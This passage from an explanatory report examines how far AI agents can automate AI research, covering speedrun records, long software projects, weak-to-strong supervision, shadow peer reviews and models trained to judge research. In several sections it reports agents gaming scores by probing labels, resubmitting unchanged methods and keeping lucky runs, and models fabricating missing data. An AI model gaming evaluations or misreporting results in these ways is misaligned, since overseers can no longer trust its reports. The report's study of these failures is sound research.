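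METR's researcher used an AI coding tool to help rate how original each record's idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newly released library, together made training about 21 times as fast. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by 3.0, and new inventions by 1.6. Much of the progress therefore required little invention, which is encouraging for automation. But inventions became more common once contributors had caught up with published research, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones.

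Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated the ideas behind these records shallow to moderate, much like recent human contributions. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The history also omits failed attempts, how much computing each agent used and how much people guided it.

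METR (2026) ran a more controlled test in July. It gave six models the 78th record, which trains in about 86 seconds, and let each work alone for up to five days with a budget of up to $10,000 for GPU time and model fees. For comparison, it estimated from interviews and code records that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% speedup. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves as much as people would for the same money. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

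Claude Opus 4.8 made the code about 1.5% faster, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, with a horizon of $2,300. At METR's estimated rate, people would have made it about 4% faster for $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but they had kept versions that happened to run fast, and their gains disappeared when METR ran the code again.

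The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and estimated that about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and about 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped updating part of the network once the error was within 0.001 of the target. This saves time only when the target is known exactly, so it is useless for training a better model. The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training text.

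These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people needed $10,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400, but at $1,000 it would be $120. METR's setup was also inefficient, with experiments making up 70–90% of most agents' costs. METR thinks a more efficient setup would reduce costs without raising the largest speedup much.

In both cases, the main obstacle was finding good ideas, not checking them. A run takes less than two minutes, and everyone agrees on the target. One human contributor told METR that "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, but most were new combinations of a few settings. In the formula for the resources needed per success, (c + v) / p, checking (v) already took little, and the low share of good proposals (p) held the agents back.

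For people, by contrast, the labor needed for each 1% speedup hardly changed as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. This is a feedback factor close to one, meaning that equal effort produced about the same percentage gain each round. The contributors said good ideas were getting harder to find, but their own tools and intuition were improving. METR doubts that this balance would last over a wider range.

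Newer models do better. The AI company Prime Intellect runs a version of the task that counts training steps instead of time, with a starting point of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5 and 39% for Opus 4.8. But these agents started behind the human record, so some of the ideas they needed may already have been public, and matching a record is easier than beating it.

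### Months of programming work

Checks that are easy to run also help with much larger programs. Ryan Greenblatt describes several trials in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering). He gave AI agents two projects that might take a person 3 to 30 years, with one or two hours of written guidance. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their program was close to beating a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

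Greenblatt attributes this to how agents work when checking is easy. An agent writes a set of tests, runs its program, fixes what fails and repeats, so a bad decision leads to another attempt instead of ruining the project. Easy checking therefore helps both when developers train the model and when the model does the work. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit is larger. In his experience, models do much better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only their developers can check, and the gap between tasks only developers can check and hard-to-check tasks is smaller.

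Greenblatt's findings seem to conflict with the Atari experiments, in which agents passed their own tests but played badly. His tasks probably had a clearer standard of success. He found agents especially good at writing replacements for existing software, where they can check their work against the old program. An agent that misunderstands an Atari game has no similar reference to check against.

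Based on these trials and others' results, Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 public models could complete, with 50% reliability, easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the tasks needed no new ideas. He expected the tasks to be far shorter at 90% reliability. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested that measuring tasks by human working time exaggerates their difficulty. The commenter would count a year-long project as a two-hour task if a large group could finish it with each person working for only two hours. By that standard, many easily checked projects are long but not especially hard.

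According to Greenblatt, not much of today's AI research can be scored automatically. Exceptions include writing fast code for a precisely specified experiment, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a good, cheap benchmark. He is unsure about collecting data and building training environments, since a flawed environment can be hard to recognize. When he gave the agents an AI research task that people had already optimized well, they made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They mostly tried small adjustments and, like METR's agents, were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

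### Research on computer systems

Research on databases, networks and data centers offers more room for new ideas, and its results can still be checked with little effort. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Barbarians at the Gate* that this research is unusually well suited to automation. Researchers find out whether a new method is faster by running it on typical workloads and measuring the result. They can usually confirm that it still works correctly, for example by checking that a load balancer has assigned every job. The code that changes is often short enough for a person to read, and simulators let researchers test many versions without a real data center.

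Cheng, Liu and colleagues tested this with OpenEvolve, the open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. One problem they gave it comes from running mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network, called experts. Some experts get more work than others, so the software has to redistribute the experts across GPUs. OpenEvolve found a way to redistribute them five times as fast as the best known method.

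A follow-up paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), extended the work to ten problems and raised that speedup to 13 times. Another system's solution to the same problem used Hamilton's method, a rule for dividing seats in a legislature. A 100-round search took one to eight hours and cost at most $30. Most searches matched or beat published methods, but one, on the cost of moving data between cloud providers, brought no improvement.

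These searches automate the design of solutions and their evaluation, which took up 21.5% and 20.1% of research time in a survey of 31 doctoral students. If both became instant, a project would finish about 1.7 times as fast, because the remaining 58.4% of the work, including choosing the problem, building the simulator and writing the paper, would take as long as before.

According to *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), testing a data system under different workloads, numbers of processor threads and kinds of failure can take hours for each version and weeks for a whole project. A program can also pass its speed benchmark while corrupting data or losing the guarantee that saved data will survive a crash. Cheng, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, for complex systems, it is hard to build simulators that are accurate and need little compute.

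### A research problem with one score

Most of these examples involve making code faster. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety instead. The question is how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

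PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on a task about which of two chat replies people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. The result shows that money could buy a large amount of progress on this problem. It doesn't show that the agents were better per hour, because they had far more working time than the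 two researchers.

The models in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) were small enough for each training run to take less than two hours. The paper says the team deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure, which most alignment problems lack. Chan and colleagues worry that automation could therefore speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety. A safety score can be especially hard to trust if a model might hide bad behavior.

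The score only partly predicted how well a method would work on other tasks and models. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one idea at that scale and suspect they applied it poorly. However, the agents also tended to exploit features of the models and data they worked with, which a different model may not share.

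The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others found correct labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

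Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from producing ideas to designing evaluations. Their own results support that view, since their agents' proposals cost little but people still had to find the ways the scoring could be gamed. In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. For deception, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. That is a better sign for transfer, although leading models are much larger than those in such experiments.

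### When only a large training run can decide

A new architecture can be scored objectively by the model's loss, which is its error on held-out text, after a given amount of computing. Two laboratories with the same training data and test would agree on the result. But METR notes that the benefit of a new training method for leading models may become clear only after millions of dollars' worth of computing. Researchers therefore start with small models and hope that the results carry over.

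A small test can favor the design that would do worse in the full run, as an invented example shows. Suppose the small test uses 1 unit of computing and the full run uses 10,000. For a run that uses C units, the part of the loss that more computing can remove is C^(−0.10) for the old design and 1.05 × C^(−0.11) for the new one.

| Computing | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 |
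| 10 | 0.794 | 0.815 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.381 |

The new design is 5% worse in the small test but 4% better at full size. The old design would need about 54% more compute to match it in the full run. A loop that kept only changes that passed the small test would discard this one.

Running all three smaller sizes would help, because the new design's disadvantage shrinks from 5% to 0.3% across them. A researcher could infer that it will soon move ahead, and the three runs together would take only about 1% of the full run's computing. But the two designs differ by only 0.002 at the third size. If chance differences between runs are larger than that, the trend is hard to establish without repeating the runs many times.

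*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that, between 2012 and 2023, efficiency gains from new algorithms grew as models used more computing power. Small-scale tests can therefore understate the benefit of the most important changes. They can also overstate the benefit of adjustments that suit only small models.

Ideas found in small tests sometimes also work in large models. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, first appeared in the NanoGPT speedrun's third record, on a model with 124 million parameters. Developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large models. But nobody could be certain it would work at that size until somebody paid for the large runs.

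Screening proposed changes with small tests makes the search cheaper, but large runs are still needed. Suppose 2% of proposed changes help at full size and each full test costs $5 million. Testing every proposal at full size would cost $250 million per success. Now suppose a $1,000 small test passes 80% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. Of 1,000 proposals, 16 good ones and 98 bad ones would go on to the full test, and all the testing would cost $571 million, or about $36 million per success. That is about a seventh of the cost without screening, but each success still takes about seven full tests. The small test would also reject four good changes, which may include the ones that help most at scale.

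Some improvements to the training process need a large training run to check, so writing proposals faster saves little. Greenblatt points out that speeding up a full-scale run can alter what the model learns, so engineers have to check the quality of the result as well as the speed. By contrast, METR expects that researchers will need little compute to check some improvements to later stages of training and to running finished models.

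An agent could also reduce the number of large runs by choosing better candidates for them. Greenblatt argues that using expensive experiments more efficiently than the best human experts would require research taste at least as good as theirs, which he thinks is at least several years away at the current rate of progress. Developers cannot easily train this skill by trial and error on full-sized experiments, because every attempt would need a large run. He thinks training on cheaper experiments might transfer to full-sized ones, and that developers could include some experiments that cost many times more than running the agent. He also thinks AI could speed up research considerably before it reaches that level, since much current progress comes from fairly routine work by fast engineers, with people supplying the ideas.

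## AI research tasks that depend on judgment

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. Researchers also use it to design experiments that could settle a question, interpret unclear results and decide when to give up on a direction. No program can yet score these decisions reliably.

### Why these decisions are hard to score

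The outcome of a research idea often comes late and depends on other people's work. A sound idea may fail because it needs a dataset that nobody has built, and a weak one may succeed because a good engineer repaired it. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Some would prefer a method that makes training 2% cheaper, while others would prefer an explanation of why an existing method works.

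Experimental design has a similar problem. An experiment is decisive if the competing explanations predict different results. A program can confirm that the code ran correctly, but it cannot rule out an overlooked explanation that predicts the same result.

When a laboratory abandons a direction, it also loses the chance to find out whether that was a mistake. Suppose 30% of directions are sound, a sound one has a 20% chance each month of producing a clear positive result, and an unsound one never produces any. After six months without such a result, the chance that the direction is sound is

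0.3 × 0.8⁶ / (0.3 × 0.8⁶ + 0.7) ≈ 10%

Stopping may well be the right decision, but about one in ten of the directions abandoned at this point would be sound. The laboratory would not learn which ones, so a model learning when to stop would have no correct answers to train on for the abandoned directions.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research direction into two problems. The first is judging whether a proposed direction is sound and worth the resources it needs. This is a form of verification, so researchers can build tests for it. The second is deciding which questions to consider at all, and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering even though work on it still scores well. A better evaluator does not solve the second problem, because it only assesses work on a given question. Even with an accurate evaluator and no cheating, a self-improvement loop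 could spend years improving a score that no longer matters.

### Two unpublished research questions

Most tests of AI research ability give an agent a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a "shadow evaluation", in which agents are given the main question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors review the result like a conference submission. The agents could not look up the paper's findings, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

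Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The first was about whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The second was about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. The goal was an alarm that, without needing the correct answers, sounds when such a model becomes less accurate on new data and stays silent when the data change harmlessly.

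Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, agent software that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credit, its own virtual computer, web access and six days, including a one-day extension. It could get reviews from a second agent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, with a median of 30%.

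The authors rejected both papers.

| | Personality traits | Alarm for TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Share of the $3,000 used | Just over a third | About 40% |

Engineering did not limit the agents, which reviewed the literature, fixed rented GPU machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to repair only one technical fault, in OpenClaw itself. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to hit errors they could not get past. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

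The agents did badly once those hypotheses ran into problems. The one studying personality traits had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other considered six ways to build the alarm and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no advantage in detecting harmful changes. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

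The agents treated failure in a small test as final, although such a failure is weak evidence against an idea. If a test would detect a sound idea only 30% of the time and never passes an unsound one, a single failure lowers the probability that the idea is sound only from 30% to 23%.

They also made poor use of criticism. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults the authors later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both final papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them.

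The AI reviews suggest that models may recognize bad research more easily than they produce good research. If so, an AI reviewer could provide a reward for training. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. Testing the reviewers properly would require good papers too.

The agents did report their results honestly and dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may not hold in other settings. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which the only correct response was to admit failure. Seven leading models failed it 34.2% of the time. All seven made up missing data, although some disclosed this.

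To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. Unlike the first agent, it found and used a real dataset whose conditions had changed. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

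Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The instructions required a paper, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present failed attempts as a finding. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

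The study also did not have people try the same questions for six days, so the rejections show that the agents fell short of a conference's standard, but not that a person would have done better. How the agents failed is more informative than their scores, since both stopped with money left and did not start again when their own reviews were poor.

AI progress may not depend on open-ended research, however. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's authors, expect agents to make AI systems more efficient quickly, because efficiency is easy to measure. They doubt that efficiency gains alone would lead to broad self-improvement, but consider it an open question whether open-ended research is essential.

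### AI-written papers that passed peer review

AI-written papers have had some success in anonymous peer review. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed in advance. The company Intology reported that a paper by its Zochi system was accepted to the main program of ACL 2025, a language technology conference. People helped prepare that paper and answer the reviewers.

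These results show that some AI-written papers can satisfy reviewers, but not how often a system produces good research. Papers are so cheap to generate that developers can submit many and announce only the successes. Chen and colleagues put the cost at about $15 per paper for the original AI Scientist. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting ten gives a 65% chance that at least one is accepted, for about $150. AI Scientist-v2's result is easier to interpret because its developers reported all three submissions, although workshops usually have lower standards than main conferences.

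Human peer review is inconsistent, and a paper can look better than the work behind it. In another test that Chen and colleagues describe, AI agents carried out whole research projects. Automated reviewers who read only the papers scored the best agent's work about as highly as the average human submission to ICLR. Reviews that also covered the code and results showed that those scores were too generous, as did a human assessment.

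### Ten problems with agreed scores

Agents do much better when people have already decided what to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten common failures of language models, including deception, flattery and giving away private information. Anthropic ran this study after its work on training strong models with weak labels. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Training for each proposed method was limited to a small model and about 30 minutes on one GPU.

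Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved, as in HarnessOpt-Bench.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved half the possible improvement on two of three benchmarks and none on the other would score zero, although its ordinary average would be one third. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

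To test whether the gains were real, the researchers measured each failure on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The leading method improved results on all ten of these benchmarks. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all tests with Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behavior in conversation.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The contest favored the agents, because they could pick the best of about 150 noisy scores while the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on the model's other abilities.

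A second comparison, more relevant to research taste, was between 30 runs in which the agents began with a human researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own starting point. Both groups did about equally well. A good first choice mattered little when an agent could try many alternatives at half an hour each. The agents also did not need to explore widely. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach based on published work.

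A monitor, followed by a full review, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. This is closer to a self-improvement loop because a model helped train a stronger one. But the agent could create only training data, not new methods, and Petri both guided the search and measured the result.

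People chose the ten failures and supplied the benchmarks. An unknown failure has no benchmark to optimize, and some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that work on such failures could progress more slowly than work on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: work that raises a number, ordinary empirical work, and conceptual work. The ten-failure study is of the first kind. The shadow evaluations are closer to ordinary empirical work, in which researchers also have to decide what to measure and what the results mean. Neither study tested conceptual work, such as working out what it would mean for a model to be honest. Experiments may not settle such questions, so automatic checks are even harder to build.

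### How often people still step in

In everyday use, people can supply the missing judgment while an agent works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how often this happens at the company. Over the previous six months, more than half of successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier assessed the sessions, and the analysis excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

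The figure counts every intervention, whether it was a small clarification or a correction that saved the task, so it doesn't show that half of these tasks would have failed without help. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But even the longest of these tasks would take a person only a day, far less time than the projects in the shadow evaluations.

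OpenAI also reports that high-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text its agents produced. The amount of text is a poor measure of planning's importance, since a decision to cancel a project can take one sentence. The company says its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028 would take over some of this work, and according to Fortune (2026) it could set its own research questions.

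### Can models learn to judge research?

One way to train judgment is to have models predict the outcomes of past research, where the results are already known. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways to get around a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from published papers, let it search earlier literature, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

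GPT-4.1 was correct about 52% of the time before fine-tuning, even with the search tool. Fine-tuning raised this to 77%. An answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make the model more likely to choose them.

The model also did better than human experts on 45 pairs about language models, getting 29 right, while the majority vote of five experts got 22. The sample is small, and choosing the best expert for each topic after seeing the results would have given 27. The low human score shows that the task is difficult even for people who work in the field.

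The model was 63.6% accurate on unpublished ideas that other researchers had already tested. An agent that could test only one idea from each pair would then choose the better one about 64% of the time instead of 50%. This is useful when experiments take a lot of resources, but the agent would still need to run them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

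The correct answers come from benchmark results, so the model learns to predict success on measures that people have already chosen, but not to judge whether the goal was worth pursuing. Citations might be better for teaching that, because they reflect how much other researchers valued a paper.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built about 720,000 pairs of papers, each from the same field and period. They trained models to use the titles, abstracts and publication dates to predict which paper in a pair had more citations. A 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. It did equally well on papers from 2025, which came out after the training data ended. Citations take years to accumulate, but the trained model can make its prediction immediately.

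They then used this judge to train another model to propose follow-up research. The model wrote several ideas for the same paper, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won, so an idea that beat five of seven rivals got 0.71. After training, the model's ideas won more often than the untrained model's. The ideas were only titles and abstracts, so winning did not show that the research would work.

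### Quality or popularity?

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it can expect. A paper may attract citations because it is good and others can build on it, but also because its topic is fashionable or many researchers want to refute it. In one example, the judge correctly favored a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data. Its reasons included "citation momentum" and how quickly each topic goes out of date. These reasons help predict how much attention a paper will get, but they do not show whether its claims are true.

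The judge's skill also transferred to other fields and to other measures of how researchers respond to papers. This makes it less likely that the model only learned quirks of citation counts, but those measures can also reflect popularity. A more direct test would use pairs in which the less-cited paper turned out to be right.

Using such a judge to choose projects could make the problem worse. If many laboratories relied on its scores, they would publish more on the topics it scored highly and cite one another's papers. A new judge trained on those citations would then seem to confirm the old scores. Training a model to maximize the judge's score also risks the effect Gao and colleagues measured, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall.

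Reviewers' scores arrive sooner than citations and measure quality more directly, although reviewers often disagree. Tong and colleagues note that earlier projects trained models on reviewers' feedback. Current models still have trouble predicting reviewers' views. Chen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, which pairs 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions with the reviewers' soundness ratings. Twelve leading models were too optimistic about the proposals to serve as a reliable first filter. The reviewing agent in the shadow evaluations was also too generous, mostly giving only a weak rejection to papers that the human experts firmly rejected.

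All these methods train or test a model's ability to judge ideas it has been given. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether a system can recognize that its question is no longer worth pursuing. They would give it a deliberately outdated or badly specified goal and score whether it notices. No such benchmark exists yet, but they describe one system that showed part of this ability. A-Evolve-Training ran four rounds of training on a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human help. Partway through, it detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while results on an outside measure were not improving. It began to count a high internal score against a candidate but kept the goal people had set.

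## Whether human science compounded without cheap checking

People have chosen research directions and judged theories for centuries without any program to score their decisions. This suggests an argument against the claim that self-improvement needs cheap verification:

1. Science has built on itself for centuries, with each generation's results helping the next to discover more.
2. Nobody could quickly or automatically check most of its important claims when other scientists began to rely on them.
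3. Therefore, knowledge can compound without cheap checking.

The argument depends on what "built on itself" means. It could mean that knowledge compounds, or only that it accumulates, like the collection of a library that buys the same number of books every year.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though they received no new data. AlphaZero also improved without outside data, but it had the rules of the game to score its play. An AI that searches for proofs can similarly check them with the proof assistant Lean. But people built modern mathematics before any proof assistant existed.

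Byrnes credits what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else a person knows. It works in any subject, and he argues that it improves with practice even without outside confirmation. In his account, progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. They can select using new evidence, discernment or both. Evolution selects by evidence alone, which takes an enormous amount of trial and error. Scientists need far fewer trials because they use discernment to decide which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

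Mathematics is not the best example, however, because another mathematician can check a written proof line by line, often within days. This checking is not automatic, but it is much faster and more reliable than most checks in science, so the natural sciences provide a harder test.

### Waiting for the stars to move

In the third century BC, the Greek astronomer Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves around the sun. If it does, nearby stars should shift slightly against more distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody could see this shift, and according to Dwarkesh Patel's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, ancient critics rejected the theory for that reason. Nicolaus Copernicus revived it in 1543. Friedrich Bessel was the first to successfully measure parallax, in 1838, about 2,100 years after Aristarchus.

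The test was sound, but the instruments were not precise enough. Bessel's star, 61 Cygni, appears to move about 0.3 arcseconds to either side of its average position (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In the late 1500s, Tycho Brahe, the best observer before the telescope, measured positions to within about 60 arcseconds. The shift was about 200 times too small for him to detect, so his failure to see it was very weak evidence against the theory.

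Other evidence did not clearly favor Copernicus at first either. Patel rates Copernicus's model as less accurate than Ptolemy's older, Earth-centered one, and no simpler. An evaluator that ranked theories by accuracy in 1543 would have kept Ptolemy's. Copernicus did explain better why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, since this has to happen when one planet overtakes another. His theory also predicted the phases of Venus, which Galileo observed in 1610. But Brahe had proposed a system in which the sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the sun, and it had both advantages too.

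Patel concludes that astronomers relied on judgment and rules of thumb that nobody understands well enough to turn into a training signal. But some of what guided them is easier to identify. Johannes Kepler replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses and in 1627 published much more accurate tables of planetary positions. Four years later, Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the sun close to the time Kepler had predicted. In 1687, Isaac Newton explained both the planets' orbits and the fall of objects on Earth with one law of gravity.

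By 1729, James Bradley had also found direct evidence that the Earth moves. While looking for parallax, he discovered a different yearly shift of about 20 arcseconds, which occurs because the Earth's motion changes the apparent direction of starlight. Astronomers had good evidence long before 1838, but they had to wait decades for each major piece. Kepler and Newton built on Copernicus's idea without waiting for a decisive test, so this case strongly supports the argument.

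### Fifty years of continental drift

Continental drift fits the argument less well. In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. He pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and that the two continents share rock formations and fossils of the same freshwater reptile. Most geologists were unconvinced. They thought land bridges that had since sunk could explain the fossils, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener had suggested were far too weak to move a continent.

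Wegener also tried to check the theory directly, using measurements of Greenland's longitude taken decades apart. They seemed to show Greenland moving west by ten meters a year or more. The North Atlantic widens by only about two and a half centimeters a year, so almost all of the apparent movement was measurement error.

A minority of geologists kept working on continental drift. In the late 1920s, Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents, and Alexander du Toit collected more geological matches between Africa and South America. After the Second World War, ships mapped the ocean floor with sonar and magnetic instruments. In 1962, Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards.

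The following year, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews worked out how to test this. New rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field occasionally reverses. A spreading sea floor should therefore have matching magnetic stripes on both sides of a ridge. The stripes also show how fast the sea floor spreads. Rock that formed during a reversal 700,000 years ago and now lies 35 kilometers from the ridge has moved five centimeters a year. In 1966, researchers published a survey of a Pacific ridge with strikingly symmetrical stripes, and by the end of the decade most geologists accepted that continents move.

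Geologists argued about continental drift for half a century, then settled the question within a few years of having a precise prediction and the instruments to test it. Until then, most of them based their work on the assumption that continents don't move. Unlike heliocentrism, drift supported little further work before there was good evidence for it.

### What took the place of a quick check

Scientists can become confident in a theory without a decisive test by combining weaker evidence. Suppose a theory has a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9, and four independent findings are each three times as likely if it is right as if it is wrong. Multiplying the odds by three four times gives 81 to 9, or 90%. But the evidence has to distinguish the theory from its rivals. The phases of Venus were strong evidence against Ptolemy's system but did not help astronomers choose between Copernicus's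 and Brahe's.

Even a successful prediction may be hard to interpret. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, by 43 arcseconds a century, so astronomers looked for another unseen planet. There was none, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. Patel points out that proposing an unseen planet was reasonable both times, and that nobody could have known beforehand that it would fail for Mercury.

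It can also be right to persist with a theory that seems to have failed. In 1815, William Prout suggested that all atomic weights are whole numbers. Chlorine's is about 35.5, and better measurements did not bring it closer to a whole number. Almost a century later, scientists learned that chlorine is a mixture of atoms, about three-quarters with a weight of 35 and a quarter with a weight of 37. Scientists who dropped every hypothesis after a fixed number of failures would have dropped Prout's.

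Some checks come from using a theory. Every working radio is evidence for the theory of electromagnetism, even if its owner doesn't understand the theory. A good instrument can also make thousands of later checks much easier, as ships' magnetic instruments did for geology.

No individual can weigh all this evidence across science. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained how a community can still share standards. Each scientist can judge their own specialty and the fields next to it. A biochemist can assess some cell biology, a cell biologist some physiology, and a physiologist some medicine. These overlaps link biochemistry to medicine even if nobody can judge both.

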